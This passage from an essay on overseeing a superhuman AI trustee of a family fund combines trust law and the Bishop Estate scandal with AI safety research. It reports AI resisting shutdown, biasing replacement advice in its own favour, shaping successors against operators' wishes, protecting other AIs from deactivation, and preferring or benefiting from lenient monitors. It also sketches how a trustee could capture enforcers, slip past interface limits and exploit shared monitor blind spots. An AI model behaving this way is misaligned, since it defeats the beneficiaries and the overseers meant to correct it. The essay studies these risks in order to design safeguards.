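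The trustee may also know far more than the judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where each side has private information. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, so better disclosure to the siblings would not necessarily make their trustee more willing to be overruled.

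In both models, the AI shares the human's goals, which makes the result more troubling. Even an honest trustee has a reason to resist removal for the children's sake if it expects its human successor to earn the trust $6 million a year less. Designers could make the AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful. They also describe earlier work in which Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

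Under trust law, a trustee that thinks a removal order is mistaken can appeal, but it must obey the order in the meantime unless a court suspends it. An AI trustee would need to treat a valid removal order as binding even when it was confident that the order would hurt the beneficiaries.

### What tests of current AI have found

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown when it would have stopped them from finishing a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a less alarming explanation, that the models' instructions conflicted and did not make clear which came first. Once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, even when told that a newer model would replace it. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced the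 resistance but did not eliminate it.

A critic replied in the comments that staying in operation helps with almost any task, and that explicitly forbidding each harmful consequence of this would not work for long. The DeepMind team did not claim that its instructions would work everywhere. The experiment at least supports a simple precaution for trusts. The instructions "Manage this fund for the children" and "hand over the fund when ordered" can conflict, so the trust instrument should state that the second takes priority.

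A trustee can also resist removal by giving biased advice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Most models reversed their advice in their own favour more than 40% of the time. As the system in use, they often invented switching costs or risks that they dismissed when they were the replacement. The bias was worst when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, because keeping the current system was then easiest to defend.

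The siblings' judge would face a similar choice, and changing trustees would have costs that are hard to estimate. A trustee's warning about those costs may be true, but the judge should get the estimate from someone else.

The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself only 3.5% of the time. But in another test it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores, so its consistency may reflect deference more than good judgment. A trustee like that would be easy to remove, but it might accept a bad successor. Migliarini and colleagues caution that their scenarios were artificial and that they measured choices, not motives.

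A trustee should have no part in building its successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models influence over how their successors were trained. Models whose idea of themselves allowed a successor to count as another self used that influence to make the successor a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence that models try to preserve themselves as "weakly plausible", because the experiments relied on contrived crises and the models might have been role-playing. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate how likely the danger is to be real.

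A court could learn less than it hoped from seeing a more capable AI trustee step down in a test, because the trustee may suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for publishing little about how such suspicion changes what Mythos does.

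### Getting the money back

Removing the trustee stops further overpayments but does not recover money already overpaid. Trust law has several ways to recover that money, but each depends on something an AI trustee may lack.

Compensation requires a defendant who can pay, and an AI may own nothing.

The siblings don't have to show a loss to claim the AI's profits, but if the AI's gain is that its favourite supplier has grown, the AI has no money to hand over.

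Tracing lets beneficiaries follow the trust's property, or whatever someone bought with it, into other people's hands. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2001), a property developer used about £20,000 of money he held on trust to help pay the premiums on his life insurance. The policy paid out £1 million when he died. The House of Lords decided, by three votes to two, that the people whose money he had taken were entitled to a proportionate share of the payout, which was far more than he took.

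Tracing attaches to the property, so it can work even if the AI owns nothing, but the property has to be identifiable. Suppose the supplier puts $5 million from the trust into an account, spends the balance down to $1 million, and then receives $9 million from other customers. The siblings can normally trace only $1 million into that account, because the later money was never theirs. An innocent supplier may also have a defence. If the supplier knew of the breach, the siblings can sue it directly, though what they recover again depends on whether it can pay.

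An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop. It is the best remedy if it comes before the money leaves, but it works only if the defendant obeys. Courts can fine or imprison people who defy them, and neither threat necessarily matters to an AI. The siblings' lawyer should therefore ask for orders against the bank and the people who run the AI's computers, who can be imprisoned if they disobey.

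### Making removal and recovery work

A bond would supply the missing defendant, a surety company. The company promises to pay the trust up to a fixed amount if the trustee fails in its duties, and then tries to recover the money from the trustee. Under the Code, a trustee needs a bond only if the court or the trust instrument requires one, and an optional clause exempts regulated financial institutions. A bond should be compulsory for an AI trustee. A $30 million bond would cover the siblings' six years of overpayments. At a hypothetical premium of 1%, it would cost $300,000 a year.

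Liability insurance is a weaker substitute for a surety bond, because policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Both could also fail if many trusts use the same AI. If copies of the siblings' trustee caused a $30 million loss in each of 51 trusts, the claims would come to $1.53 billion. A surety that had priced each trust separately might go bankrupt when the families needed it to pay.

Making the company that supplies the AI liable adds a defendant with assets and with employees who can carry out a court order. The company should be liable even if it was not careless, because a family could hardly prove that the company had trained the AI badly. This liability would also give the company a reason to test the AI before selling it. The law would need to set minimum capital for suppliers, because otherwise a large developer could supply its trustees through a subsidiary that owned nothing.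 But a company facing unlimited claims might not offer trustees to families at all, so legislators might have to cap its liability at some multiple of the fund's value.

The trust needs a standby successor, and the family needs to know how good it is, because money does not solve the problem of an irreplaceable trustee. A rival AI from another developer could manage $10 million of the siblings' fund from the start. If it earned 11% instead of 12%, the siblings would lose about $100,000 a year, plus its fee. In return, they would have a successor with a record the trustee did not write, and the trustee could divert only about $1 million before they would be better off replacing it.

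The rival AI would have to be willing to take over. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at two Californian universities in which models defied instructions in order to protect other AIs from deactivation. The scenarios were fictional, but the results are a reason not to assume that AIs from different companies will act as competitors. A human caretaker should be ready as well, even at 6%.

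The standby could also practise by taking over the whole fund for a week each year, on a date the court chose, using only the documents and passwords already held by the bank. This would expose a missing key or a position the standby couldn't understand while the old trustee was still available to explain it. Earning an annual return of 11% instead of 12% for that week would cost the fund about $19,000.

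A trustee that recognised a rehearsal of its removal could cooperate fully and still resist an actual removal. The court could reduce this risk by beginning both with the same kind of valid order transferring control, and telling the trustee only after the transfer whether it would regain control. A trustee that resisted any such order would then risk resisting a rehearsal, which would itself be grounds for removal. It might still guess correctly from other clues, such as whether the family had hired a lawyer.

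Once a successor had passed several rehearsals, the law could let the family switch to it without proving fault. The Code's existing no-fault rule still requires a court to find that removal best serves the beneficiaries, and if circumstances have not changed, one qualified beneficiary can block the request by refusing to sign it. A better rule for AI trustees would let an adult beneficiary or an independent enforcer replace the trustee with a tested standby unless someone showed that the switch would do serious harm. Nobody would have to refute the AI's account of its motives. Some families would dismiss an honest trustee because of a misunderstanding, but with a good standby that mistake would cost the siblings about $1 million a year, compared with $6 million if the only successor were human.

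The siblings would still have to prove the breach to recover what they had already lost. The AI would also have the most reason to win over whoever held the power to dismiss it.

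## Keeping courts and other enforcers independent

A power to dismiss the trustee protects the siblings only if its holder is willing to use it. Capture of an enforcer is an old problem, best known from government agencies that grow close to the industries they regulate. Capture can do more damage than a failure at any one step of enforcement, because a captured judge can refuse a request for information, accept a bad account, excuse a breach and keep the trustee in office.

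### Four routes to capture

A trustee can capture an enforcer by choosing it, paying it, making it dependent or persuading it.

Appointments usually leave a public record, so an outsider can ask who drew up the list of candidates and whom they left out. A trustee with influence over the choice could weaken enforcement nearly as much by picking someone honest but overworked, or bad with figures, as by picking a friend.

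Retainers, consulting fees and jobs that officials take soon after leaving office also leave records, but many of these payments are lawful. If the siblings' AI hired every leading expert on computing contracts at normal rates to advise the fund, the family might struggle to find one free to testify against it.

An enforcer depends on the trustee when it cannot do its job without something the trustee supplies, such as figures, software or explanations. Temporarily removing that support shows whether the enforcer can work without it. If the court's accountant cannot finish a review without the AI's tools, the court depends on the AI, even if no one intended that.

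Persuasion is the hardest route to detect because an enforcer whom the trustee has won over behaves much like one who has checked the trustee's conduct and found nothing wrong. Either could produce a long run of approvals. An outsider could test an enforcer by mixing proposals with known faults in with the real ones. An enforcer that normally catches 80% of such faults would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 tests. One that approved all five has almost certainly stopped checking properly, though the test would not show why.

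### A court that chose the trustees it judged

In Hawaii, the justices of the state Supreme Court chose the trustees of a charity worth about $10 billion and also heard its cases. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, had left about a tenth of the kingdom's land in trust to found the Kamehameha Schools. In her will, she directed the justices to fill any vacancy among the five trustees. The justices kept doing so after Hawaii became a republic, a US territory and then a state.

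The justices said they chose the Bishop Estate's trustees as private individuals. But the trust had come before their court at least 18 times in 13 years, according to *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997), the newspaper essay that began the trust's reform. King and colleagues also argued that a justice who chose a trustee carelessly could be personally liable for the harm that trustee did. If so, the justices had a reason of their own to find that the trustees had behaved well.

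The trustees also had ties to the people who chose the justices. The governor picked justices from a commission's lists, and the governor, the chief justice and the leaders of both houses of the legislature appointed the commission's members. By 1997 the trustees included a former speaker of the House, a former president of the Senate and a former chairman of the commission. Governor John Waihee had appointed all five justices. When Walter Heen, who helped write the essay, applied to join the court, a member of the commission asked him what kind of person he might choose as a trustee.

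Each trustee received about $900,000 a year, and the estate paid many of the people who might have objected. *United States* (1998), an overview of the controversy in a journal of non-profit law, lists some of the payments. The law firm of another former chairman of the commission received $15 million, and Waihee's new firm received millions soon after he left office. A bill to limit trustees' pay stalled in a House committee whose chairman received a $4,000 monthly retainer from the estate. The trustees also spent about $1 million of the charity's money lobbying against a federal law that would penalise excessive pay at charities.

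In 1994 the justices asked a panel of community leaders to propose candidates for a vacancy. King and colleagues write that the chief justice promised to choose from the panel's list, that Waihee was not on it, and that one justice asked, "Where's his name?" The justices rejected the list and later chose Gerard Jervis, a friend of Waihee's. They replied to the essay in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Justices reject 'Broken Trust' criticisms*, saying that the panel had not advertised widely, that as they understood it the panel had interviewed nobody, and that none of them could have imagined choosing Waihee. It is hard to know now who was right about the justices' motives, but the appointments and payments were enough to justify an investigation either way.

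Every year a court-appointed master reviewed the trustees' conduct. The essay quotes one former master, Jim Duffy, as saying that the trustees could "simply outlast any master". Duffy had recommended a long-term plan in 1992 and 1993, and his successor repeated the advice in 1995, but two years later there was still no plan.

A later master compared getting information from the trustees to getting it from the CIA. He found that they had reclassified $350 million of income as capital in the books, although the will required them to spend income on the schools. Neither the minutes of their meetings nor the notes to the accounts mentioned the change. The trustees replied that earlier masters could have worked it out from the information available, an argument the master called outrageous. The siblings' AI would make much the same defence by pointing to page 212.

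### How the capture ended

In 1997 Lokelani Lindsey, the trustee in charge of the schools, drove students, parents and staff to protest in public. *Legacy Betrayed* (Shapiro 2006), by the former managing editor of the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, recalls that the law professor Randall Roth brought the essay to the newspaper on 7 August. The newspaper printed it two days later. Roth's co-authors were a federal judge, a retired state judge, a priest who chaired another large trust, and a former principal of one of the schools. The essay quoted the trustee Oswald Stender by name. The justices had chosen Stender as a compromise, and he had no political ties to protect.

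The justices called the essay inaccurate and irresponsible, and pointed out that the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct had approved their role in choosing trustees. Four months later, four of the five announced that they would stop choosing them. They also began to withdraw from the estate's cases, though not always at once. In December 1998 a trial judge ordered the estate's lawyer to give Stender the minutes of his own board, which he had been requesting since April and wanted for a lawsuit to remove Lindsey. *High court bows out of Lindsey case* (Daysog, 1999) reports that the chief justice temporarily blocked that order before all five justices stepped aside.

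The governor, Ben Cayetano, had meanwhile told his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. Within weeks she concluded that the beneficiaries' rights "may be at substantial risk", according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997). She later asked the probate court, which supervises trusts, to remove all five trustees. A judge heard her request for their temporary removal in October 1998 but had not ruled two months later, although the court had received damning reports long before.

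In spring 1999 the state Senate voted Bronster out of office by 14 to 11. A.A. Smyser, a columnist and former editor at the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, blamed the old-boy network and described the trustees' lawyers as masters of delay.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, was harder for the trustees to influence. It had been auditing the estate for more than three years and threatened to revoke its tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May 1999 one judge removed Lindsey as unfit, and the next day another accepted Stender's resignation and ordered the temporary removal of the trustees who had not resigned, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit*.

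The trustees' lawyers called the IRS's demand "tantamount to extortion". The complaint had some merit, because the threatened penalty would have fallen on the schools and the court acted before a full hearing on the charges. One lawyer also argued that the trustees were too valuable to lose because the estate's stake in the bank Goldman Sachs had just produced about $2 billion, but Smyser credits that investment to an earlier trustee, Matsuo Takabuki. The siblings' judge might hear a similar argument from an AI and would need to check who had made the money.

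Stender's case against Lindsey shows that a dissenting trustee could get a colleague removed through the state's own courts. The newspaper made it harder for the governor and the justices to do nothing. The IRS's threat probably explains why the other trustees left when they did, since the court had earlier been slow to act on the same facts. This single episode doesn't show whether any of the three would have been enough alone.

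In January 2000, Judge Kevin Chang of Hawaii's First Circuit Court set up a new way of choosing trustees (*Order Granting Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure for Selection*). A committee of at least seven people screens the candidates, and the probate court chooses. Chang rejected a proposal to have appeal judges choose, partly because their process would have been closed.

The Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025) revised the procedure for selecting trustees. The trustees had asked for 15-year terms, but the judge kept them at five years, renewable once. The order bars sitting trustees and the schools' chief executive from the screening committee, and requires the trustees to publish the court filings about selection on the schools' website.

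These are improvements, but the probate court still chooses the trustees whose accounts it reviews. Future justices could also resume choosing the trustees themselves, because Chang treated the will's selection method as suspended rather than abolished. The group that regulates charities in the state attorney general's office may be a more lasting change. It dates from the scandal, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017).

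### When the trustee's reach has no outside

The people who ended the capture in Hawaii wanted little that the trustees could give them and needed little that the trustees could take away. A superhuman trustee might leave few people in that position.

An AI trustee that served alone or alongside copies of itself would have no co-trustee to dissent as Stender did. A human co-trustee could dissent, but Stender had trouble getting minutes he was entitled to see, and a co-trustee who relied on the AI to explain the records would be worse off. A newspaper could still publish a story if it had a source, but its reporters might check the story with the same AI or another built on the same model.

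An outside authority is the most likely of the three to survive, as long as it is independent of the trustee. The IRS did not depend on Hawaii's politicians for its budget or appointments. But if one AI ran trusts in every state and its developer also sold software to the tax authority, the trustee could influence that authority even if it were in another city. The danger depends heavily on how many independent AI companies there are. With several strong rivals, a court can get help from one that gains nothing from protecting the trustee.

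### Judges who rely on AI

Judges have begun to use AI, though few depend on it yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research. Almost half said their court's administrators had offered no training, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true rates of use could be lower.

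Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas judge who co-wrote the survey, described his own use of AI in Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He has AI build a timeline of a case, and sometimes asks it to suggest questions or find weaknesses in an argument. Once he has decided a case in an area he knows well, he may let it draft the ruling. He also does his own preparation and calls the AI an extra set of eyes.

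A judge who works this way still makes the decision but lets the AI affect what he notices. In the siblings' case, a timeline that left out page 212 could lose them the case even if everything in it was accurate. This could happen without any contact between the trustee and the judge if the model that produced the timeline shared the trustee's blind spots or aims.

Few companies supply courts with AI tools. Wu reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to provide them to the federal courts, and that a start-up called Learned Hand says trial courts in ten states use its product. *Courts*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Sackman, 2025), says the government has given judges in England and Wales secure versions of Microsoft Copilot. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary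 promised that AI will support judges' decisions without replacing them, and said that its use must safeguard judicial independence.

Such promises are harder to keep when judges are short of time. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state says that people without lawyers, who once filed one or two motions, can now file ten in 20 minutes. Federal courts received 62% more filings from such people, not counting prisoners, in 2025 than in 2019, though AI is not the only possible reason. A superhuman trustee could exploit this pressure to make a court dependent on AI, by filing more relevant, well-argued papers than any judge could read without it.

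In March 2026 an appeal court in California reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without verifying the citations the parties had supplied, according to Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. Lord Sales, a senior British judge, worries less about AI's mistakes than about people gradually losing the ability to spot them, as reported in TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*. If he is right, switching off the AI would not be enough to restore a court's independence.

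### Watchers built on the same models

AI systems might fail together even if nobody has captured them. Kolt expects the AI agents that write, interpret and enforce law to run on a handful of base models, because the leading models are so much better than the rest. An agent that drafts statutes and another that drafts judgments could then have the same values and make the same mistakes. He warns of a "legal monoculture", in which a flaw in one model spreads to every institution that uses it.

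Experiments support the idea that different AI models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they share a developer or an architecture, and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

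Buying AI from another company may not be enough to keep an enforcer independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model, and that a second specialised model, from another vendor, showed similar patterns. The cause could be shared training, unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters, and the data do not show which.

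The overlap between two monitors' blind spots determines how much the second one adds. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of breaches. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of breaches. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 11%, and adding more monitors with that blind spot can never bring the figure below 10%. These percentages assume that breaches occur at random, but a trustee that knew about the blind spot would put all its breaches there.

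A monitor might also be lenient without any agreement between it and the trustee. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge the same action less harshly when the context implies that it was their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where a strict monitor is most useful. A trustee monitored by a copy of itself could benefit from this bias if the copy treated the trustee's decisions as its own.

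Many models also seem to prefer a lenient monitor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose who would check their work. Models that chose an AI monitor over a human said that it was more efficient and less of a burden. The study then offered an AI monitor alongside junior, senior and lead human monitors, with otherwise identical descriptions. The choices indicated that most models preferred the most lenient monitor, whatever reasons they gave.

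Deliberate collusion would be worse. In the experiment Toback described, models protected other AIs from deactivation. This is a good reason to test a proposed monitor on faults planted in the trustee's work before relying on it, and to give the trustee no say in choosing it, although the experiment does not show that a monitor would cover up a breach of trust.

Kolt also worries that an AI might help make the rules that bind it. His example is an AI that wants to trade cryptocurrency, and so drafts lenient regulations or enforces the existing ones weakly. Governments have started using AI to draft laws, beginning with a Brazilian city in 2023. Anthropic has also acknowledged that several Claude models helped write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, in many cases supplying first drafts. This shows how easily an AI can come to work on its own rules without scheming, though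 it is not an example of capture, because the company invited the help and people decided what to keep.

The Bishop Estate's trustees had to pay lobbyists to influence the law on trustee compensation, and those payments were evidence against them. If a legislature asked the siblings' AI to help draft a new trust code, the AI could propose a slightly looser definition of "material fact" without making any payments that could serve as evidence.

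### Repairs

Recusal, in which a judge with a conflict of interest steps aside, was slow in Hawaii, and the chief justice was to choose the substitutes. With an AI trustee, the rule should cover software as well as judges. A court hearing the siblings' case should not use a model from the trustee's developer, even to summarise the papers. A judiciary that buys all its models from one company should therefore arrange a second supplier before it needs one. Legislatures could apply the same rule when drafting trust law.

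Rotation limits how long a trustee has to win an enforcer over, but each new enforcer has to learn about the trust from scratch. Duffy complained that trustees outlasted the masters, and an AI trustee that never retires could outlast every enforcer. By contrast, Duffy's successor Benjamin Matsubara criticised the Bishop Estate's lack of a plan in 1995 and was still advising the court as one of three special masters in 2024. Courts could get some of the benefits of both rotation and experience by replacing one member of a small team at a time. Assigning judges at random would also stop the trustee from timing a request for approval to reach the judge it preferred.

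The bank that holds the siblings' shares could pay the enforcer under an instruction that only the court can change, so that the trustee has no control over the enforcer's pay. A fixed sum is better than a percentage of the fund, which would give the enforcer a reason to keep a disloyal trustee that earned high returns. The trustee should also be barred from hiring the enforcer, or anyone from the enforcer's firm, for several years after the enforcer leaves the job. That would make the job less attractive, so the pay might have to be higher.

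Monitors from different developers would help to the extent that they make different mistakes. A court could measure this by giving several candidates the same set of planted breaches and choosing the pair that missed the fewest in common. A weaker monitor that makes different mistakes might be a better partner for the best one than a near copy with a higher score. The court would have to keep the test secret and change it often, since the trustee could otherwise learn which breaches both monitors miss.

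An enforcer in another jurisdiction would be the nearest equivalent of the IRS. It should have a more precise power than the IRS had, such as the right to freeze large payments while a court investigates, so that it can stop the trustee without harming the beneficiaries. It would need authority over a bank that holds some of the assets, and its own AI supplier, unconnected with the trustee. The trustee must not be able to remove the enforcer by moving the trust to another state. However, a distant enforcer knows less about the family and may act too late or for reasons of its own.

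### Who watches the watchers?

Each of these repairs adds another enforcer, which someone could also capture. If every enforcer needs another to oversee it, the chain either never ends or stops at an enforcer that no one oversees.

No arrangement can guarantee an honest enforcer, as the objection says, but enforcement does not need a perfect enforcer if several imperfect ones can act separately. Suppose the siblings have three enforcers, and the trustee has an independent 30% chance of capturing each one. If any enforcer can bring a case alone, the trustee must capture all three to block enforcement, and the chance of that is 2.7%. If all three must agree before anyone acts, capturing one is enough, and the chance of capturing at least one is about 66%.

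They can also watch one another, so the chain of oversight does not have to be endless. The bank can report an enforcer who takes money from the trustee, and the enforcer can report a bank that lets a suspicious payment through. A judge with no stake in either can hear both complaints.

More watchers also mean more false accusations. If each of the three wrongly sued an honest trustee in 3% of years, the trustee would face at least one such suit in about 9% of years. That rate is probably acceptable for a $100 million fund, but it might not be for a small one.

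The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the enforcers are independent. If all three used the same model, or had spent years taking the AI's advice, the capture of one would make the capture of the others more likely, and the 2.7% figure would be far too low. A superhuman trustee would have strong reason to bring this about, perhaps simply by being the most useful adviser they had ever had.

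## Choosing the terms before the trustee takes office

Enforcers are easiest to keep independent before the trustee has become useful to any of them. If the siblings' grandfather is the settlor, he can refuse to sign, pick a rival AI, or insist on tests and a bond until he hands over the $100 million. Once the AI has the property, he may have to ask a court for things he could have demanded before.

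The settlor must also decide whether to keep the power to revoke the trust and take the money back. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trust is revocable unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable. While the settlor can revoke it, the trustee owes its duties to him alone, and he is a powerful enforcer because he can end the trust without proving a breach. But this power normally ends when he dies, and until then the AI has a strong reason to win him over. After five years of daily conversations with the AI, he might agree to drop a limit he once thought essential.

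An irrevocable trust protects the terms from that kind of persuasion and often brings tax advantages, but the settlor can no longer correct his own mistakes alone. A cap on computing costs that seems generous in 2026 could cripple the fund by 2046. Under the Code, a court can change the trust to deal with circumstances the settlor did not foresee. The settlor and all the beneficiaries can also generally agree to change it, so the AI could still get its limits loosened by persuading all of them.

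A rule that makes limits on the trustee easier to tighten than to loosen would keep much of the protection with fewer drawbacks. The trust instrument could let a court tighten any limit at once, but loosen one only after a year's wait and a hearing at which someone argues against the change. Limits would tend to accumulate over the decades, and the family might end up with a superhuman trustee that could do little except hold government bonds. But they could see that happening and apply to the court, whereas they might never notice the harm from wrongly removing a limit.

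### Duties that no clause can remove

Settlors can excuse a trustee from liability for most kinds of failure. *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) is the leading English case on how far they can go. Paula Armitage was 17 when a court approved new terms for a family trust, under which the trustees were not liable for any loss unless their own "actual fraud" had caused it. The Court of Appeal held that the clause was valid and protected them even if they had been grossly negligent. Lord Justice Millett wrote that every trust has an "irreducible core" of duties, but he included only the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, and left out the duties of skill, care and prudence.

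Such a clause would suit a superhuman trustee very well. If the siblings' AI overpaid its supplier because it misjudged the market, they would recover nothing from it. If it overpaid to help the supplier, they would have to prove that it knew the payments were against their interests or did not care whether they were. Their only remaining claim would therefore depend on the AI's state of mind, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

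Other places set the minimum higher. Jersey and Guernsey forbid clauses that excuse gross negligence, and the Uniform Trust Code does not let a clause excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries. *The Irreducible Core of Trusts in New Zealand* considers whether the duty of care and the duty to account and identify the trust property belong in the core. For an AI trustee, the duty to account may be the most valuable of these, because a court can check whether an account exists and matches the bank's records without deciding whether the AI was honest.

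The Code also presumes that a trustee who drafted the clause abused its position, unless the trustee proves that the clause was fair and that the settlor knew what it said. Legislators should extend the presumption to any clause suggested by the AI trustee or another copy of its model. The grandfather might well ask an AI to draft the instrument, and it could be the same AI that is being considered as trustee.

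In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, which according to Forkast would impose fiduciary-style duties that users cannot waive. Non-waivable duties would protect families that sign standard terms without reading them, but they would also prevent a settlor from knowingly accepting more risk in exchange for a cheaper or bolder trustee.

### Splitting the trustee's powers

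A drafter can also weaken a duty without deleting it. *The Irreducible Cores of Trustee Obligations* gives the example of a trustee that must follow the directions of a protector who owes no fiduciary duties. The trustee still formally has its duties, but the protector makes the decisions.

American lawyers call a trust split in this way a directed trust. It can work well, for example when an investment firm chooses the shares and a bank handles payments and paperwork. The risk is that each blames the other, or that neither is responsible, as in Erskine's hypothetical trust. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model statute from 2017, partly addresses this by giving the director, the party that instructs the trustee, the same duties as a trustee with similar powers. The trustee must follow the director's instructions unless doing so would be wilful misconduct, and by default it has no duty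 to monitor the director. If the director is an AI that owns nothing, the family could therefore have a claim against the AI, which cannot pay, but none against the bank that followed its instructions.

A split is safer if it limits the AI's actions without relieving anyone of responsibility. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against controlling AI agents with the incentives and penalties used for human agents. They would rely partly on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one computer system accepts from another. If the bank's interface has no command for paying a new supplier, the AI cannot pay one through it, even if the threat of a fine would not deter it.

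This would suit a trustee that sanctions may not deter, but the interface has to cover every way for value to leave the fund. Suppose the AI may buy and sell investments but may not pay suppliers. It could still buy shares privately from the computing company, paying $10 million for shares worth only $5 million. The bank would record this as an investment, although the supplier would have received an extra $5 million. Limiting the AI to assets that trade on public markets would make such a purchase much harder, but would also rule out land, private companies and perhaps some of its best investment ideas. A superhuman trustee might also find a flaw in the interface's software or persuade a bank employee to enter the payment by hand.

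Caps limit the gain from a breach rather than raise the chance of catching it. The AI could evade a cap on single transactions by splitting its payments, so a cap on total annual payments to suppliers works better. The fund needs about $3 million of computing a year, so a $4 million cap would limit the overpayment to $1 million a year. In the harder case earlier, where the AI had an 8.4% chance of being held to account, the cap would reduce the sanction needed to deter a breach from about $60 million to about $12 million. But if computing prices doubled, an honest AI would have to buy less than the fund needed until a court raised the cap.

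An AI appointed for a fixed term of three years leaves office when the term ends unless someone reappoints it, so the family can replace it then without proving a breach. But a trustee that expects to leave has less to lose in its final months, so its bond should outlast its term. Leaving office can also start the Code's five-year limit on lawsuits. The instrument should therefore make each new term conditional on the AI's supplier agreeing not to rely on that limit until the younger child is an adult. The AI will also have the strongest incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment.

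Delay is most useful before acts that nobody can undo, such as signing a ten-year contract or moving the trust to another state, but it helps only if someone uses the time to review them. Suppose each bad contract would cost the fund $5 million and a reviewer stops one in five. The delay then saves an average of $1 million for every bad contract the AI attempts. If waiting costs the fund $100,000 a year in missed opportunities, the delay is worthwhile when the AI would attempt more than one bad contract every ten years.

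The settlor could also require a second trustee to approve large decisions. If there are only two trustees, either can normally block the other, so the siblings' AI could not sign the computing contract alone. A human second trustee would probably struggle to find fault with the AI's proposals and might stop reading them after approving a few hundred good ones. Another AI could read everything, but adding more AIs can make each one less careful.

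### When several AIs share the work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

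With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With two weaker models, the gap was between about one and five points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a more capable model does not always make a worse team, but a settlor could not predict a team's behavior by testing one member.

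The researchers attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

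Having agents review one another's work did not reliably improve safety, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was also unreliable. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required and to give one agent the job of making the whole system safe, with authority to change any part of it. In a test on consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the ethical ratings of teams using Claude Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

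Trust law makes co-trustees responsible for monitoring one another, which resembles the unreliable instruction to every programmer. The comparison is loose because the agents in the experiment faced no liability and all ran on Claude models. None had a hidden aim, so the results are about neglect rather than disloyalty. But neglect alone could cause the siblings' loss. One AI might choose the supplier, another check that the invoices match the contract, and a third write the annual report. All three could do their jobs correctly without anyone asking whether $8 million was a fair price.

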